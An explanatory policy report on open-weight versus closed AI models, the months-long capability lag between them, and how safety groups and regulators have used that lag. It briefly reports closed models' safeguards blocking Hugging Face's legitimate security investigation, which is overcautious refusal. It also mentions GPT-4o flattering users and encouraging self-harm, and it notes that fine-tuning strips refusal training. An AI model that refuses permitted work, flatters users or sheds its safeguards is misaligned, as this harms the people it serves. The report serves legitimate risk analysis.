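# The capability gap between open-weight and closed AI models, and its role in AI safety groups' positions on open release

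## Open-weight models, closed models and the risks of release

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight AI model. A closed model stays with its developer, and other people can use it only through an interface the developer controls, such as a chat website or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model). The most capable models are closed. Open-weight models tend to match them some months later, and people who worry about the risks of advanced AI disagree over what that delay implies. Some have treated it as a reason to tolerate open releases, because dangerous abilities would appear first in closed models, whose developers can still restrict them.

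### What a download contains

A language model turns a user's text into a reply through a long series of arithmetic operations, and its weights are the numbers that determine what those operations produce. Developers find these numbers through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's outputs. Training is the expensive part. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed. Anyone who downloads the finished weights avoids that expense. They can run the model on their own or rented machines, study its internals, share copies, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data.

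Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models can run on a personal device, while others need specialised machines. He adds that most of the capable ones are now Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

People often use "open source" loosely to describe all of these models. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that places few restrictions on users. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training code and data private, and some also restrict use. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, sets conditions that open-source licences normally do not. A fully open release would include weights, data and code, with no limits on use. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know how a model was trained, since weights alone reveal little about its data or development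 history. It matters much less for the risks of release, because a person needs only the weights to run and modify the model.

### Which safeguards survive release

The developer of a closed model can put safeguards around it. Classifiers (smaller automated systems that sort text into categories) check requests and replies for signs of harm. Staff watch for patterns of abuse, verify who customers are and ban those who break the rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, automatically screens queries for hacking and biological-weapons risks and can shut down accounts, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026). These safeguards depend on requests passing through computers the developer controls. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer cannot see their requests or block them. It can publish a classifier alongside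 the weights, but users can leave it switched off.

Other safeguards are part of the weights themselves. The main one is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The downloaded model keeps this training, but anyone who has the weights can alter them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) treat this as a defining difficulty in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a paper with four contributors from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. They describe 16 unsolved problems, from filtering training data to tracing altered copies, and conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removal burdensome. Inventors of tamper-resistant methods often report strong results, but outside testers have generally found the methods much weaker. Thousands of text models with their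 safeguards disabled are already in circulation.

Most users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove a model's safeguards. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can remove them once and publish the unsafe version, which ordinary users then download and run directly. Safeguards can also weaken by accident when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless data for a harmless purpose.

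The most promising defence is to filter hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never acquires the knowledge and there is less for anyone to reactivate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering is ten times as effective as defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. However, a user can still supply the missing information in a document, and one attempt at filtering, on OpenAI's gpt-oss models, proved ineffective. Researchers also do not know whether filtering can separate knowledge that attackers use from knowledge that defenders need, and the two overlap heavily in computer security.

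Few developers publish evidence of how well their open-weight models resist tampering. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found that only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing for deliberate tampering. They caution that other developers may have run such tests without reporting them. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families released from January 2025 to April 2026 against four evaluation practices they consider suited to open weights. One family met all four and most met none. The two papers have similar findings, but they are not fully independent because Casper worked on both.

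Attackers also get past the safeguards of closed models at a high rate, and customers who are allowed to fine-tune a closed model can sometimes override its refusals. But unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the developer of a closed model has a chance to notice and respond.

### Why no one can recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the open-weight models it released that August, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which deters casual users, but determined users can still find a copy that someone else saved or reposted. Similarly,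 a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it.

A developer that keeps its weights private can still release them later, but it cannot undo a release. This is the main argument for staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step. Tse and colleagues' framework gives GLM-5.3 as an example. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, first let vetted security partners examine the model, then opened it through an API, and published the weights last. Z.ai staff helped write the framework, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct. Staging gives a developer time to find problems and change its mind before it publishes the weights, but publishing them is still irreversible.

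### What openness offers

A security breach in July 2026 illustrates two benefits of open-weight models, private use and independence from a supplier's decisions. Autonomous AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that the staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own infrastructure. This let them analyse the attack while keeping the attackers' data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company. Hospitals and banks have similar reasons to keep their data in-house.

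Open weights also let people adapt a model in ways a closed developer might never bother to, such as tuning it for a minority language or for medical note-taking. Open-weight models can be cheap, too. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the European bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90%, by the bank's own figure, after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models.

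Safety research provides a stronger reason to release weights than critics of openness sometimes acknowledge. Some work on how models reach their answers requires direct access to the weights, which an ordinary API does not give. Researchers also need to repeat each other's experiments, and closed developers regularly retire the models used in them. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 let outsiders study the safety of a model close to the best then available. However, some questions, such as where a model's biases originate, cannot be answered from the weights alone and require the training data, which few developers release.

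Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, also argue that open weights help competition by lowering the barriers for companies building products with AI. Open weights also let more people decide what a model should and should not do, they argue, whereas a closed developer decides this alone. They add that open weights are unlikely to reduce the market power of the few firms that supply computing power and specialised chips, and that a company that wants to train a leading model from scratch still has to pay to do so.

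### Marginal risk

Almost any capable tool can do harm, so knowing that someone could misuse an open-weight model is little help in deciding whether to release it. Kapoor and colleagues proposed assessing marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the harm people could already do with closed models or older technology, such as web search. For example, an open model may give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but the release adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

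Their procedure has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people who might carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer. The group checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those studies had not demonstrated that open models increase the risk, though the dangers they described could still be real.

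The group also found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, which have real victims and no easy defence. It found low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, since attackers and defenders had both used such tools for years. That second judgement dates from early 2024 and rested on the assumption that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. Whether they do depends a good deal on how far open models trail closed ones.

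The added risk attributed to an open release can depend on the baseline. The release removes every control that depends on access when compared with a closed model of equal ability, but adds only a little ability when compared with the previous open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many small steps can add up to a large increase in risk, even if each one looked acceptable. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their method, which does not weigh risks against benefits, cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and leaves out scenarios in which AI systems take over.

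### Frontier, lag, threshold and crux

The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached by a given date. Developers usually have stronger models in-house, but the term includes them only where stated. The lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, range from three months to about a year. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to act before comparable abilities become available without the same safeguards.

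The danger threshold is the level of capability at which unrestricted access to a model would make serious harm substantially easier. Nobody knows exactly where it lies, and it may change. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for an open release than for the same model behind an interface, because an evaluator has to consider the most a skilled person could get out of the weights. They also think the threshold depends on how well a society can absorb the harm, so better defences would raise it.

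A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's position. The length of the lag between closed and open-weight models is a crux for someone who accepts open releases only because the lag is long, but not for someone who would accept the same releases with no lag at all.

### Misuse, loss of control and concentration of power

People who describe themselves as worried about AI safety may have different risks in mind. Misuse means people deliberately using a model to cause harm, and open release makes the model available to people a closed developer would refuse or ban. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct. Open release lets more researchers study that problem, but it also spreads copies that no one can switch off. Concentration of power means a few companies or governments gaining outsized control through AI, and open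 release works against it by giving others capable models that nobody can take away.

The evidence is most direct for misuse. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk more than closed release does. This does not show that open release makes no difference. Some of the people most afraid of losing control consider open weights a distraction. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the danger lies in frontier companies using AI to build ever stronger AI, that current open models are not capable enough for this, and that companies behind the frontier lack the computing power. The pseudonymous writer discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

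A longer lag gives defenders more time to prepare for misuse, but it also raises the risk of concentrated power, because a handful of companies hold the strongest models alone for longer. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers preventing that kind of concentration the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*. She also co-wrote, with Casper, the paper on open technical problems, which acknowledges that releasing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, and that withholding the weights of others might concentrate a great deal of power.

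## What safety groups said about open weights in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Seger and colleagues published one of the first detailed arguments for keeping some model weights private. Over the following year, safety groups, campaigners for openness and the American government all took positions. Most of their arguments were about how dangerous a model was or how much good openness did. In July 2024 a government agency gave the clearest early explanation of why it matters how far open models lag behind closed ones.

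### The case for withholding some weights

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm, but argued that some models likely to arrive soon would be too risky to release openly, "at least initially". Seger then worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. More than 20 people put their names to the paper, but this did not commit each of them to every claim.

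The group's main worry was extreme harm, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. Supporters of open release often reply that publishing software code lets many people find and fix its flaws. Seger and colleagues drew on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to explain why AI may be different. Publishing knowledge helps attackers less if they could have obtained it anyway. It helps defenders more if many people will work on solutions, good solutions exist, and those solutions spread easily.

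Ordinary software does well by these standards. Attackers can often find its flaws without help, patches usually work, and automatic updates deliver them. The flaws of an AI model are harder to trace and harder to fix completely. Some remedies require changes in society that the model's developer cannot make. Users may also refuse a safer version, because safety updates often remove abilities they want to keep. The group concluded that open release favours attackers more for AI than for software, but called this tentative because the balance varies with the model and its use.

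They also doubted that cost would keep attackers from using dangerous models. They estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million training the largest Llama 2 model, while anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. An attacker might need only a few answers from a model to find, for instance, one serious flaw in a power grid's software.

They therefore recommended that developers assess a model before releasing it, including what someone could do by fine-tuning it, and consider alternatives such as staged release or access for vetted researchers. They also recommended that governments enforce these precautions when the stakes are high enough, perhaps through licensing or liability law. They added that a model too dangerous to release at first might become safe later, once society has better defences.

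The delay in that last point lasts until society can cope with the model, however long that takes, which distinguishes it from the lag argument, though it can look like an early version of it. A model could trail the frontier by several years and still not meet that condition. Seger and colleagues explained in a footnote that they wrote about "highly capable" models instead of "frontier" ones because the frontier keeps moving, so some dangerous systems will end up behind it. They thought developers should still be cautious about releasing those systems.

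Another footnote shows how quickly others can catch up. Training GPT-3, the most powerful language model of June 2020, cost at least $4.6 million by one estimate. By September 2022, because of better chips and more efficient methods, a developer could in theory have trained an equally powerful model for $450,000, about a tenth as much. The group also expected weights to leak often. Meta had shared its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but within about a week the weights were on the open internet. A leak like that immediately ends the lag for that model.

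The group did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to release. They declined to predict how risky the next generation would be, but thought it prudent to prepare for models capable of extreme harm. In effect, they tolerated the open models of 2023 because those models' capabilities were still limited, a reason that would have held even if closed models had been no better.

### The case for openness

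More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published in October 2023. They included Yann LeCun of Meta, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and several people from Mistral, a French company that releases open-weight models. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but pointed out that the same was true of proprietary technology and argued that wider access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the belief that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and feared that rushed regulation would concentrate power.

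They asked for investment in open approaches that would support independent research, help regulators examine large AI systems, and make it easier for new developers to enter the field. They did not mention open models' lag behind closed ones, and their reasoning does not depend on it. If public scrutiny makes a model safer, it should do so whether the model is at the frontier or a year behind.

The statement is less convincing on misuse. Outside researchers can show that a model is biased or unreliable, and its developer can then improve it, but scrutiny offers less protection against a model that works well and helps someone carry out an attack, particularly once copies are circulating. The signatories also acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models, so a signature is not evidence that someone favoured releasing everything.

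Two of the signatories, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, came from EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and releases open models and does safety research. EleutherAI backed a second letter in March 2024, according to APH Networks' *Mozilla Pushes Feds to Embrace Truly Open, Transparent AI Models*. In that letter, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, urged the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in deciding whether to regulate the publication of open models. According to APH Networks, the backers argued that open development encourages innovation and makes it easier for regulators to examine models for risks.

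Not all safety researchers wanted closed models; EleutherAI, for example, supported openness. Its position resembled Mozilla's and did not depend on open models being weaker than closed ones.

### Demands for limits or a halt

Other groups wanted firmer controls. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, made two main recommendations in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024). The first was to find better ways to predict when developers might build highly capable AI, and the second was to stop the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The forecasting proposal concerned when dangerous abilities would arrive, not how long open developers would take to reproduce them. The proposed restriction depended on a model's risk, so the group could have argued for it however far open models lagged behind closed ones.

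The Center for AI Safety is best known for a one-sentence statement of May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by the centre's Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, recommended that developers of dangerous systems offer only controlled access through cloud services, and that developers show a model poses minimal risk of serious harm before they open-source it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. The test is based on a model's risk rather than how its capabilities compare with those of other models, so either the most capable model or one well behind the frontier could pass or fail.

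PauseAI, a protest movement founded in 2023, called for an international halt to training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until their developers could guarantee safety. In September 2023, Holly Elmore, who went on to lead its American branch, organised a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office against the company's release of model weights, which the protesters called "irreversible proliferation". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, said in its May 2024 communications strategy that it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

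The lag between closed and open models does not help the case for a general halt to AI development. If a closed model is too dangerous to build, it matters little that an open copy would take another year. A halt would also have to bind open developers, who would otherwise continue towards the level at which closed developers had stopped. Supporters of a halt could still prefer a longer lag while development continued, but that preference is separate from the demand for a halt.

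### Compute thresholds and SB 1047

Lawmakers often decided which models to regulate by how much computation went into training them. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government if they were training models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

No open-weight model had crossed that threshold by mid-2024. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model, which is less than two-fifths of the threshold. A rule based on the threshold therefore did not cover existing open models. It was also likely to apply to closed models first, because most of the companies planning the largest training runs kept their weights private. The rule could thus fit open models' lag behind closed ones even if lawmakers never mentioned or considered that lag.

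State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Its developer would have had to publish a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. These included mass casualties and attacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

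The shutdown duty alarmed open-source developers because they could not switch off copies on other people's machines. Legislators responded by limiting it to models and modified versions that the developer controlled. A company that had published its weights would not have violated the duty if other people kept running them. Before release, however, it would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and any modified version from causing critical harm. Responsibility would have passed to someone who modified the model only if they spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune it.

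Three outside organisations sponsored California's SB 1047, meaning they helped write it and campaigned for it: the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth campaign group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Action California, an economic policy group. The bill's threshold excluded every open-weight model then available, as well as smaller closed models. The bill is therefore better evidence that its sponsors wanted to regulate the largest training runs than that they accepted open models that trail the frontier, as is sometimes inferred.

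Opponents of the bill included Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng. They argued that a developer cannot foresee everything others might do with a modified model, and that the threat of liability would discourage companies from publishing weights. Supporters replied that start-ups and academics fell far below the threshold. Both points were reasonable, because the bill would have placed no duties on the open models people were using but could have affected whether Meta released its next one. Universities and small companies relied on Meta's releases.

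California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

His criticism also shows why a compute threshold is a poor substitute for tracking the lag. If the cost of reproducing a $100 million model fell as fast as the cost of reproducing GPT-3 did, another developer could match it for about $10 million a little over two years later. SB 1047 would have covered the original model but not the cheaper one, even if the original was closed and anyone could download the cheaper one's weights.

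### NTIA's decision to monitor

Biden's order also told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to study the risks and benefits of widely available weights. In its request for public comment, published in the Federal Register (2024), NTIA asked whether anyone could estimate the time between the deployment of a closed model and of an open one with similar performance, how that time might change, and what it depended on. It also asked whether the 10²⁶ cutoff would remain a useful guide to risk.

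Withers (2024) addressed the question about timing in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He discussed how growing costs and secrecy could make open-weight models lag further behind closed ones.

NTIA received 332 comments and published its conclusions on 30 July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the risks and keep the option to act. NTIA presented this as a policy that supported making the key components of powerful models widely available.

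NTIA based its decision partly on Kapoor and colleagues' test of marginal risk, since it did not consider the added danger of open weights well enough established. It also thought an immediate ban would make the evidence harder to collect, because outside researchers would lose access to the models they needed to study. Restrictions in the United States would also achieve little if developers in other countries kept publishing similar models.

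NTIA acknowledged that monitoring may reveal a danger only after someone has built or released a model that poses it. Since no one can recall open weights, restrictions work best when they are in place before an open model has a dangerous capability.

NTIA proposed watching closed models as a leading indicator, meaning that their current abilities suggest what open models will be able to do later. The government could test the strongest closed models for dangerous abilities and prepare a response before an open model caught up. NTIA called the time available for this the "policymaking runway" and told the government to assess and monitor its length. Officials could compare how open and closed models performed on complex tasks over time, which would help them see when an open model was about to catch up.

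This made the lag an explicit part of American policy advice several months before Epoch AI published its estimate. NTIA treated the lag as time to gather evidence and decide whether to restrict the next open model. It did not claim that a long lag makes open release safe.

NTIA gave an example of how officials might decide whether to restrict access to models that could help people build weapons. They would ask how much expertise a person needs to build a particular weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person could get the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it using legally unrestricted supplies, the government should consider limiting access to certain models or to the materials. If the supplier were heavily regulated, the government might do nothing. NTIA offered these thresholds only as an illustration. Under this approach, a dangerous ability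 would not automatically lead to a ban on open weights, because another control might be cheaper or more effective.

The agency was also wary of relying on size or computation. It noted that Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion parameters, outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests, although the executive order's definition of a potentially dangerous model required "tens of billions" of parameters. Computation could serve as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, but officials would also need to test what those models could do.

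The plan had a practical problem because, as NTIA admitted, the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks and respond to them effectively. A year of lead time would be of limited use if the government needed two years to hire specialists, agree on a threshold and obtain the legal power to act.

### The lag as a premise in November 2024

On 5 November 2024, Time reported Epoch AI's finding that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In a passage Time quoted, Epoch's researchers described the lag as a window in which policymakers and AI companies could assess frontier capabilities before they reached open models. This was similar to NTIA's runway, but Epoch included AI companies among those who could use the time.

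Seger, by then at the British think tank Demos, told Time in the same article that if the gap kept widening, people concerned with frontier safety could worry less about open models, because new dangers would appear first in closed models, which are easier to regulate. If the gap narrowed, she said, they would need to think much harder about whether, how and when to regulate open development. She expected that to be difficult because open development has no central organisation to regulate.

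The table sets this beside the earlier positions. "None" means that the position as stated does not rely on the lag.

| Group | Position in 2023–24 | Role of the lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seger and co-authors | Withhold some highly capable models until defences improve | None; caution also applies behind the frontier | Seger and colleagues |
| Mozilla signatories | Openness and scrutiny make AI safer | None | Mozilla |
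| EleutherAI | Be cautious about regulating open models | None in its reported case | APH Networks |
| Center for AI Safety | Show minimal risk before open release; regulate the largest training runs | None in the release test; at most implicit in SB 1047's threshold | *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*; SB 1047 |
| Center for AI Policy | Keep high-risk weights from wide release | None in its two main recommendations | Center for AI Policy |
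| PauseAI | Halt training beyond GPT-4's level until it is safe | None | PauseAI's proposal |
| MIRI | Shut down frontier development worldwide | None | MIRI's 2024 communications strategy |
| NTIA | Monitor now, keep the option to restrict | Explicit: time to gather evidence and act | NTIA |
| Epoch AI | Use the lag to assess new capabilities | Explicit | Time |
| Elizabeth Seger, November 2024 | Worry less about open models if the gap widens, think harder about regulation if it narrows | Explicit | Time |

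Seger's statement comes closest of these to treating a lag as a reason to tolerate open releases, but it was conditional, and she made it without the endorsement of her 2023 co-authors. It is also slightly at odds with their joint warning about dangerous models behind the frontier. The two are compatible if regulators use the lag to see where a danger will appear first, while the decision to release a particular model still depends on what that model can do. On that reading, a wide gap justifies giving open models less attention for a time, but a model that crosses the danger threshold late is still dangerous.

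She did not tell Time how wide the gap would have to be. She asked policymakers to spell out each harm they feared and how openness would lead to it, so that they could find the best point to intervene.

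## How a lag becomes a reason to tolerate open releases

Neither Epoch AI nor Seger spelled out everything that has to be true for a lag to make open releases tolerable. The full argument has five premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities appear in closed models before they appear in open-weight ones.
2. Someone tests the closed models for these capabilities and tells the people who could act on the results.
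3. Those people can build defences before open-weight models catch up, and they do.
4. The lag will last, so the same thing will happen with the next dangerous capability.
5. Open-weight models have benefits worth keeping.

If all five hold, governments and developers can tolerate open-weight models that trail the frontier, and use the lag to prepare for what those models will be able to do.

If a dangerous capability appeared first in an open-weight model, defenders would get no head start and nobody could withdraw the model. A closed model that had the capability first would give defenders time to prepare before open models caught up, but that time would be wasted if nobody looked for the capability or the developer kept quiet about it. In June 2026, the American government temporarily banned access to Anthropic's Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. *The Next Mythos Moments*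 (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) warns that, after this ban, a company that finds dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to tell officials, since no rule requires it to.

If defences are impossible, or nobody builds them, a warning only lets people foresee harm they cannot stop. The warning is then a reason to withhold the open model.

If the lag does not last, the argument may hold for one capability but fail for the next. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expects cheaply trained models to approach the best ones over time, because each extra dollar spent on computing power improves a model less than the previous dollar did. A policy that relies on the lag therefore needs someone to keep measuring how long the lag is.

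Finally, a lag is a reason to accept the added risk of open models only if they offer substantial benefits that closed ones don't. Someone who values those benefits highly enough may accept open releases even without a lag. For example, the essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, gives a rough estimate that open-weight models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. The essay describes this estimate as very uncertain, but still concludes that such releases probably do more good than harm, because they help outside researchers study loss of control and make the public more aware of AI. That conclusion depends on believing that AI takeover is quite likely, and the essay puts the probability at roughly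 30%.

A commenter replied that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, open models would still provide most of the research benefit even if they stayed well behind the frontier.

### Why leading developers get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained why the biggest spenders tend to discover a capability first and others acquire it later. In their account, capabilities spread mainly because training gets cheaper, so they would spread even if nobody published weights.

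Training a system to label a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips performed more operations per dollar and better algorithms needed fewer operations. The group expressed this as two functions. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, which produce a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Therefore *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), and because both functions improve over time, the same investment buys a better model each year.

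This lowers the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance, which the group called the access effect, and raises the performance available for any fixed budget, which they called the performance effect. They illustrated both with a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some capability X. As training becomes more efficient, the large developer reaches X first because it spends the most. Further improvements bring X within the company's budget and eventually within the individual's. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's account for general readers, the large developer has already found a more dangerous capability, Y, by the time the company reaches X.

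So a leading developer can stay ahead indefinitely even if everything it discovers spreads to others. This supports the premise that closed models reach new capabilities first, as long as the biggest spenders keep their weights private.

The basic model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant and that all developers benefit equally from better methods. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending faster than everyone else and increasingly keep their methods secret, both of which widen their lead. The lead narrows on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a much larger budget can improve performance very little.

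Pilz and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that leading developers reach dangerous capabilities first. Some of these capabilities may appear in specialised models that take little computation to train, such as ones that predict how a virus interacts with its host. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3. Testing only the largest general-purpose models could miss such dangers.

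The group used the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. Developers can use this time to test what the capability allows and warn governments. They can also use their stronger models for defence, for instance to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Governments can tighten control over other things an attacker would need, such as laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA.

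The group still did not favour open release. They warned that publishing an advanced model's weights ends the critical period immediately, and they recommended sharing weights only with responsible researchers. In their example, if the middling company publishes its model, the individual has capability X that day, without waiting for training to become affordable. The lag therefore depends on how soon any one developer reaches the capability and publishes its model, however many others keep their weights private.

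### How long the lag has to be

In a simple model, a capability reaches closed models at time *t* and open-weight models *L* months later. Defences are ready *D* months after *t*, including the time it takes someone to notice the danger. The lag is long enough to prepare only if *L* is at least *D*.

The table shows what happens when the lag falls from 12 months to 4. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real danger.

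| Time defences need (*D*) | Lag of 12 months | Lag of 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Ready 9 months early | Ready 1 month early |
| 9 months | Ready 3 months early | Ready 5 months late |

If a closed model gains the capability in January, an open model matches it the following January with the longer lag, or in May with the shorter one. Defences that take three months are ready in April, before the open model arrives in either case. Defences that take nine months are ready in October. That is soon enough with the longer lag, but with the shorter one attackers will have had the open model since May. Knowing that the lag has shrunk is therefore not enough to tell whether defences will be ready in time, because that also depends on how long they take to prepare.

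Noticing the danger quickly matters as much as building defences quickly. If a dangerous capability goes unnoticed for two months and defences then take three months to build, *D* is five months and a four-month lag is too short. Finding the capability a month sooner through better testing helps as much as lengthening the lag by a month.

Some defenders also need more time to prepare than others. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, says a six-month lag could become "a window for defenders to prepare". But it points out that Anthropic first shared Mythos with large companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. A small hospital probably needs more time than Amazon to secure its systems, and it may hear about the danger later.

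Someone also has to build the defences. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that if restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, governments should urgently invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has a poor record on this. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the president can restrict an AI company with a single order.

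*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, is more pessimistic about preparation. It argues that people refuse to make even small sacrifices before a disaster and then overreact after one. If so, defenders might waste a 12-month lag as thoroughly as a 4-month one. The blogger expects governments to ban open-weight AI after the first serious attack, but a ban then would not remove copies already downloaded.

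The model is crude because it treats defences as either finished or absent, although half-finished ones often help, and being a month late is better than being five months late. Still, it shows that a lag only postpones open access to a dangerous capability. If developers keep publishing, open-weight models have the capability at *t* + *L*, whatever the value of *L*. If no defence exists, no lag is long enough. Pilz and colleagues feared that this might be true of some biological dangers, since even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. They thought governments should prepare ways to restrict the spread of such capabilities.

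### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) makes a fuller case for using the interval. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that people could misuse, and building technical safeguards. Toner agreed that AI might make catastrophic attacks much easier, but doubted that anyone could stop such models from spreading for more than a couple of years.

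She bases this on a distinction between what she calls frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. Knowing how fast AI is advancing is a frontier target, and a government pursuing it needs to watch only the largest and most expensive systems. Stopping a novice from engineering smallpox in a garage is a fixed-capability target, and it requires a government to control every system above a certain level of capability, even as these systems get cheaper each year.

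Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks a permanent attempt to contain AI would likewise grow more invasive and less effective.

Toner proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The year before, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had urged more attention to adaptation as a complement to changing what AI systems can do, and Toner ties that work to the lag.

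For computer security, she suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their practices and building the abilities of the best models into widely used defensive software. For biology, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as sketches.

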